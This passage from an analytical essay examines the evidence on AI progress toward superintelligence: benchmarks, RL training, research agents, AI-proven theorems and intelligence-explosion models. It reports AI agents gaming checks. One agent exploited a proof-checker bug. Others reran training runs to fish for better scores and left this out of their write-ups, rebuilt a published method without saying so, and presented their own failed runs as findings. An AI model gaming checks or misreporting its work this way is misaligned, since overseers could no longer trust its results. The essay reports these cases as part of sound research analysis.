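GPT-6 Astra does something like this on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. As the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) explains in *ARC-AGI-3*, the agent sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. It gets no instructions, so it has to find out what its actions do, work out what counts as winning, and then plan how to win a series of increasingly hard levels.

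The score for a level is the square of the ratio of human actions to agent actions. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the typical person who finished the level gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best at launch | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
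| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The two setups differ in what the model can remember during a game. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and its private reasoning is deleted after every move. The version that OpenAI examined in July also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. The adapted setup keeps the private reasoning and replaces the record with a summary when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that these changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The often-quoted jump from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra exaggerates the difference between the models because it mixes the two setups.

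Neither change gives the model any information about the games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI series, considers general settings fair if they were not developed for the test and every customer can use them. The adapted score is probably the better measure of what a model can work out, while the standard score shows how much worse it does when it has to decide at each move what to write down.

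A score of 100% is well above what an average person would get. The foundation says humans can solve every game, but a game qualified if at least two of ten testers finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, while playing, the model kept notes in a compact code for where objects were, how they affected one another and which actions had to come next. In a separate experiment, it could also write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to model the guards' patrols and a third to check its predictions against what happened in the game. This is very close to the loop of prediction, planning and correction that LeCun describes, except that the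 world model consists of notes and code instead of learned vectors.

These results make it hard to argue that language models can't build a world model. No developer is known to have switched to a JEPA-like design to achieve them. GPT-6 Astra may be a looped transformer, but that is still a transformer. ARC Prize also lists scores of 99% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 98% for Claude Fable 5.2, presumably with adapted setups.

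It is still unclear how far GPT-6 Astra's ability to make world models extends. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who has long argued that AI needs symbolic world models, found it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that GPT-6 Astra makes them. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he calls the robustness of this ability the key question and expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. ARC Prize also notes that its games have fixed rules and goals and contain no chance events. In a business negotiation, the rules and goals can change and chance events can affect the outcome.

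Training aimed at this kind of puzzle may also have helped. The foundation believes it did on the two earlier ARC-AGI tests, partly because Gemini 3 used the tests' colour numbering without being told it. To reduce the problem, the foundation made the private ARC-AGI-3 games different from the public ones. Specialised systems can still do well. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56% with a system that runs offline.

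### Perception and consistency

A model that can build a good world model must still see what is in front of it correctly and get the easy steps right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The study collected six answers to each question and estimated how often a model would get all four variants right four times each, or sixteen correct answers in a row.

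The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% on this stricter measure. About 73% of all wrong answers came from visual mistakes, mostly misjudging positions and directions or miscounting objects. Extra reasoning hardly helped with these. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its consistency score on mathematical and rule-following tasks rose from 55% to 98%, but on vision tasks it rose only from 67% to 70%. The model had probably lost details when it encoded the image, so it couldn't reason about them. The models had no tools in this test, and an agent that can zoom in on part of a picture might recover some of these details.

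Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the underlying ability and mainly fail to use it consistently. But the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, seems to have blind spots rather than a problem with consistency. It got 97.9% of questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right all four times, so it was inconsistent on very few questions and got about 2% wrong nearly every time. The paper's measure of ability can miss such blind spots, because it counts a model as able to solve a family of questions if it succeeds once in sixteen tries, even if it always fails one of the four variants. Weaker models really are inconsistent. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite got 84% right at least once in four tries but only 53% all four times.

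The comparison with people is less clear than the test's name suggests. Human raters answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on one try, a lower rate than the leading models, and nobody tested whether they could do so repeatedly. If a person's errors were independent, that rate would give only a 21% chance of sixteen correct answers in a row. The selection of questions also distorts the scores of both models and people, since at least one earlier model had failed each question and at least three of four raters had solved the original version in each family. The more informative result is that people did best on the visual questions, where models did worst.

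This weakness is shrinking quickly, so better perception doesn't seem to require a breakthrough. On visual families, the score for sixteen correct answers rose from 74% for GPT-6 Astra to 90% for GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two and a half months later. Anthropic's score rose from 31% with Claude Fable 5.1 to 62% with Claude Fable 5.2 in a similar time.

Reliable planning is harder to judge because every question in this test takes a single answer. Kelly and colleagues cite research in which agents' consistency improved more slowly than their average accuracy. An agent can compensate by checking its work where a reliable check exists. But in a long legal negotiation or a drug trial, it may not learn of an early mistake until months later, which would make it hard to catch nine mistakes out of ten.

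### Would superintelligence need a body?

Yuan and Chua (2026), in *Situation Perception*, argue that superintelligence depends on the ability to build internal simulations of possible worlds, revise them and act on them. They point to infants, who learn about objects and causes by moving around and handling things, but they don't require a system to have a body. Their requirements are abstract prediction, compressed long-term memory, and active learning, in which a system acts and corrects its predictions. It can do this in a computer game. One of their proposed tests, much like Patel's, is to learn a new game without a manual.

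Physical experience could still teach things that people rarely write down, such as how a worn bearing feels or how hard to press on a vein. Video captures some of this, but not touch or force. The visual errors in Humanity's First Exam, such as misjudging a position in a picture, could come from a lack of physical experience or just from a poor image encoder. The rapid improvement between releases makes a poor encoder the more likely cause.

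A direct test would be to train two models on the same text, images and video, add a large amount of robot data for one of them, and compare them on physical problems that don't involve a robot. If the robot data helped a lot with, say, predicting which of several unfamiliar structures would collapse, that would be good reason to think language models lack something they can learn efficiently only through physical interaction.

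Even then, the superintelligence wouldn't need a body, since it could learn from data collected by ordinary robots. It would need experiments to make progress in fields such as biology, but it could design them and have technicians or automated laboratories carry them out, as many laboratory heads do now.

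## Going beyond human examples and checkable answers

A system that designs experiments adds little if its designs are only as good as those in the papers it learned from. Pretraining doesn't obviously make them better, because it trains a model to predict what people wrote, including their mistakes. Suppose 70% of the solutions to an exam problem in the training text are right and the other 30% all contain the same error. The model that predicts these solutions best gives the right answer a probability of 70% and the error 30%. If it answers by sampling from these probabilities, it is wrong as often as the people it learned from.

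A model trained to imitate people does better if it always gives the likeliest answer, provided that most people get the question right. Researchers led by Edwin Zhang showed this in 2024 with a transformer that learned chess from players rated no higher than 1,000. When it chose the likeliest moves, it played at about 1,500. Players blunder in different places, so the likeliest move is usually sound. A model can also combine knowledge that no single person has. But imitation helps much less with questions that most people get wrong or that nobody has answered.

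### Learning from results

Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks scores an attempt by its result, not by its resemblance to human work. In a common version, the model makes a group of attempts at one problem, and a checker gives each attempt a reward r of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The training program then computes

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

where r̄ is the average reward of the group. It makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. If two of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.125, so each success gets +0.875 and each failure −0.125. A successful attempt gets the same credit whether it follows a textbook or uses a method that nobody has written down.

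If all 16 attempts fail, every A is zero and the model learns nothing. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, a group of 16 attempts contains a success only 1.6% of the time. The model must therefore solve a problem occasionally before it can learn to solve it reliably, so developers have to supply problems of the right difficulty.

This raises the suspicion that the method adds no new abilities. In 2025, researchers at Tsinghua University compared models before and after such training. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when given hundreds. The researchers concluded that the training mostly made existing abilities more reliable. This seems unlikely to be a general limit, because AI systems have now proved theorems no human could prove. However, those systems can also spend days searching for an answer, which may explain part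 of their success.

### Iterated distillation and amplification

A model can also learn from its own best work. Iterated distillation and amplification does this in a loop:

1. *Amplify.* Give the model much more computation than usual for each question. It can reason for longer, make many attempts, use tools, or split the question among copies of itself.
2. *Distil.* Train the model to give the improved answers directly, at its normal cost.
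3. *Repeat.* The new model's quick answers are now closer to the old model's slow ones, so the same extra computation can take it further.

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and colleagues described a version in which copies of a weaker model each work on part of a task. Genewein and colleagues list it as a possible way to build up a system's abilities while keeping it aligned with human intentions.

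The best-known success of such a loop is in Go. The AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 first learned to imitate human play from about 30 million positions in human games, then improved by playing against itself. In the second game, which it won, it made a move that its network estimated a human player would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of making. AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, used no human games.

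AlphaGo Zero's network looks at a position and gives a probability p(a) for each move a, along with a forecast v of the result. Before each move, the program uses the network to guide a search through 1,600 simulated continuations and records the share π(a) that began with each move. When the game ends, the result z is +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Training then minimises

(z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) ln p(a)

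plus a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large. The squared term improves the forecasts. The other term makes the network's first guess resemble the outcome of the search. If the network gave a move 10% and the search gave it 60%, training pushes the 10% up towards 60%, and the next search starts from better guesses.

After three days of this training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. A later version was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. With that gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, so it could learn a great deal from the search's results.

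### When nobody can check the answer

The rules of Go determine who won, so AlphaGo Zero could not overrate a bad move for long. No such rules determine whether a research plan is good, so a person or a machine has to judge it. Suppose 10% of a model's plans are good, and a judge accepts 90% of the good plans and 30% of the bad ones. Each round of training makes the model's plans more like the accepted ones.

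| After round | Share of good plans if the judge's mistakes are random | Share if the same kind of bad plan always fools the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 23% |
| 3 | 75% | 21% |
| 4 | 90% | 20% |

In the right-hand column, 30% of the bad plans are of a kind the judge always accepts, perhaps because they are confident and well formatted. After one round, all the remaining bad plans are of this kind, and the share of good ones begins to fall. A mediocre judge can therefore be enough if the model can't learn the judge's mistakes, but reinforcement learning is good at finding them. If one answer in 10,000 fools a judge completely, ten attempts will rarely include one, but 100,000 attempts almost certainly will.

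Developers have two main substitutes for a checker. One is a reward model, a second network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. It gives each answer a score s so that

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

and reinforcement learning then uses the score as its reward. This works well for making a model more helpful. In OpenAI's tests from 2022, raters preferred a model with 1.3 billion weights that had this training to one with 175 billion weights that didn't. But the score becomes unreliable under pressure. In later OpenAI experiments, quality rose and then fell as training went on, even while the reward model's score kept rising. (A larger model stood in for human judgement of quality.)

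The other substitute is a rubric, in which an expert lists what a good answer must contain and a model grades the answer on each item. This turns one vague judgement into many easier ones, but it covers only what the expert thought of. A rubric can reward a research plan for having a control group, but it is much less useful for judging whether the research question was worth asking.

If AI models judge research better than they do it, developers could use their reviews as a training signal. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had two agents write papers and revise them after AI reviews. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that human experts later made. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts. Another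 reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight. Models may also be biased judges of their own work, since Hong found in November 2026 that they preferred their own output to better human work.

Even a formal checker can fail. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference where agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a problem for a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Several agents denounced the cheating and organised a boycott, but they could not stop it.

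To extend the loop to tasks of judgement, as *AI 2027* expects, developers would need a judge whose mistakes the model can't exploit, or one that improves as fast as the model. Genewein and colleagues consider the general problem unsolved.

### Does the skill carry over?

Developers might not need a judge for every kind of work if training on checkable tasks also improved the rest. Chan and colleagues say a key question is how widely this kind of learning generalises. A developer could test this by giving a model more reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and changing nothing else. Experts would then grade open-ended work from the old and new versions, such as their choice of research problems, without knowing which version produced it. The experiment would show whether the grades rise, and whether they keep rising for as long as the scores on checkable tasks do.

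No leading developer is known to have published such an experiment. The available evidence compares finished models, which differ in many other ways. It suggests that skill carries over only partly, even between checkable fields. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. According to Lee, the model set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software engineering index, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

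Epoch AI tests models on its own work, including open-ended tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, in which six models tried 11 tasks such as designing a graphic or planning a research project. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting an average of 65% of the requirements for an employee's work. Models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that called for judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into usable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

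A score of 65% doesn't mean 65% of the job is done, because the models may have met the easy requirements. Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back all of these outputs. But they had removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

In November, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on open-ended work and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's capability index. Models with similar benchmark scores can therefore perform very differently on open-ended work, which counts against the idea that skill carries over automatically. If the two rounds are comparable, though, Anthropic's best model gained 17 points within weeks, so progress on open-ended work hasn't stalled.

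### Inventing a training method

A harder test is to make a discovery that people have made but the model has never seen. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report on one such test, InnovationEval. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, without internet access, to invent a training method better than a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method people recently invented in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

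Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training. At similar training times, the part of the method that fitted the task achieved 15%, and Sol seems to have achieved this by copying earlier methods. Fable 5 achieved 2%, effectively no improvement. Both agents reran nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol's write-up didn't mention its own.

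The comparison is demanding because SDPO is a published success, and many human research projects of similar size presumably produce nothing as good. A fairer baseline would be several human researchers with the same task and computers.

Models struggled with implementation as well as with coming up with ideas. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training but still didn't match its results. GPT-6 Astra came closest, by partly rebuilding SDPO without saying so. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several failed experiments.

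### Two rejected papers

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could carry out a whole research project, using the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about the "personas" that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given unfamiliar data. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, and additional money for GPUs. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agent's two papers as they would conference submissions, and gave them a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

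The agents did all the engineering. They debugged rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction about this beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents' opening hypotheses also resembled those the human authors had started with. But they then tested ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, treated failure there as conclusive, and switched to weaker ideas. The agent on the personas project planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Each agent finished with more than half of its budget for model calls unspent.

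When reviewers criticised the research design, the two agents added caveats instead of changing it. One human author wrote that the agent had concluded from a few failed attempts that no such method could work. Unlike the agents in InnovationEval, these two did not try to inflate their results, and they gave up their more marketable claims readily, perhaps too readily.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also spent months on their own approach and might have favoured it. But the faults they found were basic, and repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all of them again. Newer models have since come out, so the study is better evidence of the kinds of mistakes agents make than of how often they make them now.

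Some results look more favourable. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, a system that wrote a paper that passed the first round of review at a conference workshop with a 70% acceptance rate. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the system's developers submitted three papers and one scored high enough, so it usually fell short of even this lenient standard. In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent once surpassed the method of a paper that a leading conference had selected as one of its best, but it couldn't do so reliably.

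### What was new in the mathematics

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence that AI can be original, because AI has proved theorems that nobody had proved before, so it had no proof to imitate. How original a result is depends on what people had already supplied, which differs a good deal across three examples.

*Faster matrix multiplication.* Multiplying two 2-by-2 tables of numbers the usual way takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to do it with seven by first adding and subtracting entries. Applying his method twice multiplies 4-by-4 tables with 49 multiplications. In 2025 DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes changes to programs and a checker scores them, found a method that needs 48. It uses complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1, but also works on tables of ordinary numbers. Applied repeatedly to 4,096-by-4,096 tables,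 it needs about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method. People had tried for 56 years to improve on 49 in this way. The combination of terms was new, but the goal and the form of the answer came from Strassen.

*The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture.* If a quantum computer reads its input T times, the probability that it answers yes is a polynomial in the input bits, of degree at most 2T. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that unless such a polynomial is nearly constant, at least one bit is influential, meaning that flipping it often changes the polynomial's value noticeably. (The average of a million random bits has no influential bit, but it is nearly constant because it is almost always close to a half.) If they are right, an ordinary computer could read the most influential bit, simplify the polynomial and repeat. After relatively few readings, it could predict the quantum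 computer's answer for most inputs.

Aaronson and Ambainis had worked out this consequence themselves, but they had not proved that an influential bit always exists. An AI system proved it in 2026. Its argument was new, but people had come up with the statement, the notion of influence and the reason to care about them.

*Blow-up in a fluid.* The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can blow up, meaning that some quantity such as its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. In the forced version of the problem, an outside force may also stir the fluid. Genewein and colleagues list a 2026 proof by OpenAI that such a blow-up can happen. Such a proof requires constructing a flow and a force that produce a blow-up, chosen from infinitely many possibilities, and then controlling every small error in the calculation.

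Other results are too long for people to judge their ideas quickly. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a proof, made with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about the distribution of prime numbers. *A Riemann proof made with Claude arrives open to any checker* (Linford, 2026) reports that the Lean version compiles and that a prose draft ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading it at 100 pages a day would take almost seven years. The written version of OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies the physics of the atomic nucleus, is 1,147 pages long. On 12 November, *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reported that physicists chosen by OpenAI had affirmed the computer-checked version, but that the written one had not yet been released.

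Lean can check whether such a proof is correct, but not whether it relies on a powerful new idea or on an enormous number of familiar steps. The difference may matter less for superintelligence than it does to mathematicians. A system that could settle any question by combining known techniques on a superhuman scale would be extremely capable. The worry is about questions that known techniques and concepts can't settle.

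### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues call this worry the abstraction barrier. Co-author Alexander Lerchner, who proposed the hypothesis, argues that computation alone can't discover basic new concepts, because doing so requires an agent to experience the physical world and connect symbols to it. Language models learn from text by people who have already done this. The models recombine concepts such as force and cause, which took humanity millennia to develop and which the models might never have discovered alone.

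The report supports this with a thought experiment about a model trained on as much text as today's models, but where the text contains only the science known before Newton. Such a model seems very unlikely to work out general relativity, since it would lack calculus and the theories of gravitation and electromagnetism.

The example sets the bar too high. No person of that time would have worked out general relativity either, and Einstein had two more centuries of physics and mathematics to build on. A fairer test would be whether the model could take the next step and invent calculus. Nobody can run the experiment as described, because far too little text survives from before Newton, and a model trained on less text might fail simply for lack of data.

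The mathematical results count against a strong version of the barrier, on which AI systems can only restate what people know. They are weaker evidence that AI can form new concepts, because in the matrix and quantum examples people had already defined the problem and most of the terms needed to solve it. A long proof usually needs some definitions of its own, but the important ones are useful elsewhere too. If mathematicians used a definition from an AI proof in work on other problems, that would be a good sign that AI had formed a real concept. It is too early to expect much of this, and the length of the proofs will delay it.

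Games provide better evidence. DeepMind researchers searched inside AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo Zero that taught itself chess as well as Go, for chess concepts that human games lacked. They turned these into puzzles for four grandmasters, all of whom solved more such puzzles after studying AlphaZero's moves. AlphaZero had therefore formed concepts without human examples that some of the world's best players didn't know but could learn.

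Lerchner could fairly reply that chess is already symbolic. Its pieces and squares are exact, so AlphaZero never had to extract them from raw experience as physicists had to extract the idea of force. But this reply narrows the barrier to new concepts about the physical world, and neither proofs nor games can test whether that barrier exists. AlphaZero also learned from the results of its own actions, which is close to the remedy Genewein and colleagues suggest. They think a system might have to form concepts from raw sensor data and test them against reality, which would limit it to the speed of its experiments. Developers already use reinforcement learning widely, though mostly on tasks that people have put into symbols.

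### Is research taste one ability?

Even with the right concepts, a researcher needs research taste, which is skill at choosing which problems, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. Accounts seem to conflict on how much of it AI has. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, says that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. But according to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June that humans were responsible for only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions, at least between major paradigm shifts.

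Both can be true, because counting decisions is a poor measure of who has the taste. People might make only five of a project's hundred decisions about direction, but if one of those five is what the project is about, it could matter more than the other 99 together.

The tests also suggest that taste has parts, and that models are much better at some than at others.

| Part of research taste | Evidence from 2026 | Usual wait for feedback in AI research |
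|---|---|---|
| Predicting which ideas will work | Sometimes better than experts, as Chan and colleagues report | Hours to weeks |
| Proposing sensible hypotheses | Close to the experts' own first ideas in Kirgis and colleagues' study | Days to months |
| Designing a convincing experiment | Weak in both Kirgis and colleagues' study and Epoch AI's tests | Days to months |
| Knowing when to persist and when to start again | Weak; agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours | Months |
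| Choosing an important problem | Little direct evidence; people still mostly do it | Years |

Kirgis and colleagues disagree about what their agents lacked. Some blame a lack of creativity, others poor judgement, and others a tendency to get locked into an early belief. A general lack of ideas is the least convincing explanation, because the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable. However, the table combines different models and different tests, so part of the pattern could be accidental. A better study would score many models on every part of taste. If the scores rose and fell together, taste would be closer to a single ability, and training on one part would be more likely to improve the rest.

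If the parts are separate, developers can probably train the upper rows of the table with methods they already have. A model can predict the outcomes of a thousand small experiments, run them, and learn from its errors. Training a model to choose important problems is harder, because it takes years to find out which problems were important. Developers could ask a model to pick the most promising research directions of 2015 and compare its choices with what happened. But if the model's training text covers the transformer, it already contains one of the answers. Developers would need a model whose training text stops in 2015 and that is still good enough at research for the test to be informative.

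## AI systems that find the remaining breakthroughs themselves

Nobody knows how to give AI systems lasting memory or good research taste, but many forecasters aren't troubled by this because they expect AI systems to work it out. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) traces the idea to the statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 he argued that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity could design a machine better than itself, since designing machines is an intellectual activity. He predicted that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

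The term now usually means an AI-driven speed-up that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The process behind it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. According to METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), some people use that phrase for any feedback of this kind, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for improvement that needs no human help. People who agree on the facts can therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

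### The argument

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the authors concluded that such feedback could overcome diminishing returns and greatly accelerate AI progress. Applied to the missing breakthroughs, the argument goes:

1. AI systems will soon be able to do most or all AI research.
2. The extra research effort will keep raising the pace of progress, even though new ideas get harder to find.
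3. Nothing else, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments, will hold the pace down.
4. The progress will include whatever new methods superintelligence needs.
5. Therefore people don't have to know those methods in advance.

People who make this argument often leave the fourth premise unstated, and it is probably the hardest to support.

The first premise has the most evidence behind it. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. They tentatively extrapolate that AI will be able to carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. Patel expects AI systems as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Agents have shown weak research design in tests, which is a reason to expect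 the last part of the work to take longer.

### How progress could speed itself up

Let A be a measure of AI capability. The simplest model of the loop is

dA/dt = kA^p

The left side is the speed of progress, k is a constant, and the exponent p describes how much a better AI speeds up further improvement. If p is 1, a system twice as capable improves twice as fast, which gives exponential growth with a constant doubling time. If p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

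| Exponent p | First four doublings, in months | Time for all doublings together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6, 8.5, 12, 17 | Unlimited |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | Unlimited |
| 1.5 | 6, 4.2, 3.0, 2.1 | About 20 months |

With p = 1.5, each doubling of A multiplies the percentage growth rate by √2, so the next doubling takes 1/√2, or about 71%, as long. Infinitely many doublings therefore take a total of 6 / (1 − 0.707), or about 20 months. The first ten make A about 1,000 times as large, and all the later ones together take less than three weeks.

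Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects A to become infinite. The usual view is that the equation could describe a long stretch of progress well but stop applying before that point, just as exponential growth describes bacteria until they run out of food.

### The time one round takes

Ord has a more specific objection to the infinite result. The equation assumes that every improvement in A immediately speeds up the next one. In practice, AI systems improve in rounds, because somebody has to train a new model before it can help with research. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If it has a minimum, only a limited number of rounds fit into any finite period. Each round adds a finite amount, however large, so A stays finite.

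The difference is large even over two years. The next table compares the smooth equation for p = 1.5 with a version in which improvements take effect only once every six months. Both start at the same speed of progress.

| Months | Smooth growth | Six-month rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 5.8 | 2.8 |
| 18 | 68 | 5.4 |
| 24 | Already infinite | 13 |
| 36 | – | 187 |

Growth in the right-hand column is still faster than exponential, because A rises by a larger percentage in each round, but it never becomes infinite. In the simple equation, faster-than-exponential growth always becomes infinite. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of that equation, and that when feedback comes in rounds, growth normally keeps accelerating without becoming infinite.

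A reaches infinity only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. Ray Solomonoff, a founder of AI, described such a case in 1985. If AI researchers run on computers whose speed they keep doubling, and the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, and the whole series ends after four years. If generations instead take 6, 3, 2 and 1.5 months, with the nth taking 6/n months, they become arbitrarily short, but their total length grows without limit, so A never reaches infinity. When generations do shrink fast enough, A reaches infinity even if each one adds only a fixed amount.

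Ord's examples of real generation times range from decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines, to months for a better pretraining method, to seconds for a change to the software around a model. The fastest loops probably run out of improvements soon if the model itself stays the same. He therefore finds it plausible that growth would first accelerate as AI takes over the research and the generation time falls. Growth would then settle at a much faster exponential rate once the generation time can't fall further, and finally level off as capability approaches some limit.

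Ord's correction matters less for safety than for the mathematics. He points out that a steady tenfold speed-up, with no further acceleration, would still fit a decade of progress into every year.

### Whether extra effort beats diminishing returns

Economists have a standard way to estimate the exponent. In their model of research, progress depends on the number of researchers L and on how much they have already discovered:

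dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here δ is the productivity of a researcher. The exponent λ measures how much more a larger workforce achieves, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. When AI does the research on a fixed stock of computers, doubling efficiency means twice as many AI researchers can run, so L grows in proportion to A. Substituting this gives the earlier equation with p = 1 + λ − β.

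Chan and colleagues report a different number, the returns to research effort, r = λ/β. (Ord uses r for the exponent that is p here.) Progress accelerates when r is above 1, which is also when p is above 1, but the two can differ a good deal. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, then r is 1.5 and p is 1.2. Each doubling would then take 87% as long as the last. Mistaking r for p would give 71%.

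Chan and colleagues take their estimates from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Across three subfields of AI research, the central values of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaged over the three, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so p is 1.39. This value is almost the same as r only because β is close to 1 here.

With these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, and progress becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on recent gains in training efficiency, and find that progress reaches the tenfold pace after about 17 months. But the same calculation gives infinitely fast progress after about 19 months, so the model is already close to breaking down when it produces the tenfold figure.

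The estimates are shaky. The 90% intervals for the three subfields run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so two of them include values at which progress would slow down. The average λ of 1.40 is also suspiciously high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if they never got in each other's way. Ord, like most economists, takes λ to be at most 1. If λ were 1 and β stayed the same, r would be 0.99 and progress would not accelerate, though re-estimating λ would probably change β too.

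A likely reason for the high λ is that computing power grew along with the research workforce, so the estimate credits researchers with some of the progress that came from more computing power. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They also give reasons why estimates of r could be too low. For example, most leave out improvements made after pretraining. It seems that r could be above or below 1.

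Research effort would at least increase enormously. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that once AI matches the research effort of all humans, the effort supplied by AI would keep growing about 25-fold a year, while human effort grows by less than 5%. They get the 25-fold figure by multiplying a tenfold yearly gain in running efficiency by 2.5-fold growth in available computing power. A feedback loop that relied on software alone would get only the tenfold gain.

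### What else could hold the pace down

Even a million good AI researchers need computers to test their ideas. According to a computer-generated summary of Ho and Whitfill's article, if computing power accounts for two-thirds of research input, the returns to extra researchers fall about threefold, to below 1. On that assumption, doubling the number of researchers without adding computing power raises total research input by only 26%.

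Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers another formula, in which researchers and computers can only partly replace each other. If both start out equally important, it is

pace = (½R^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

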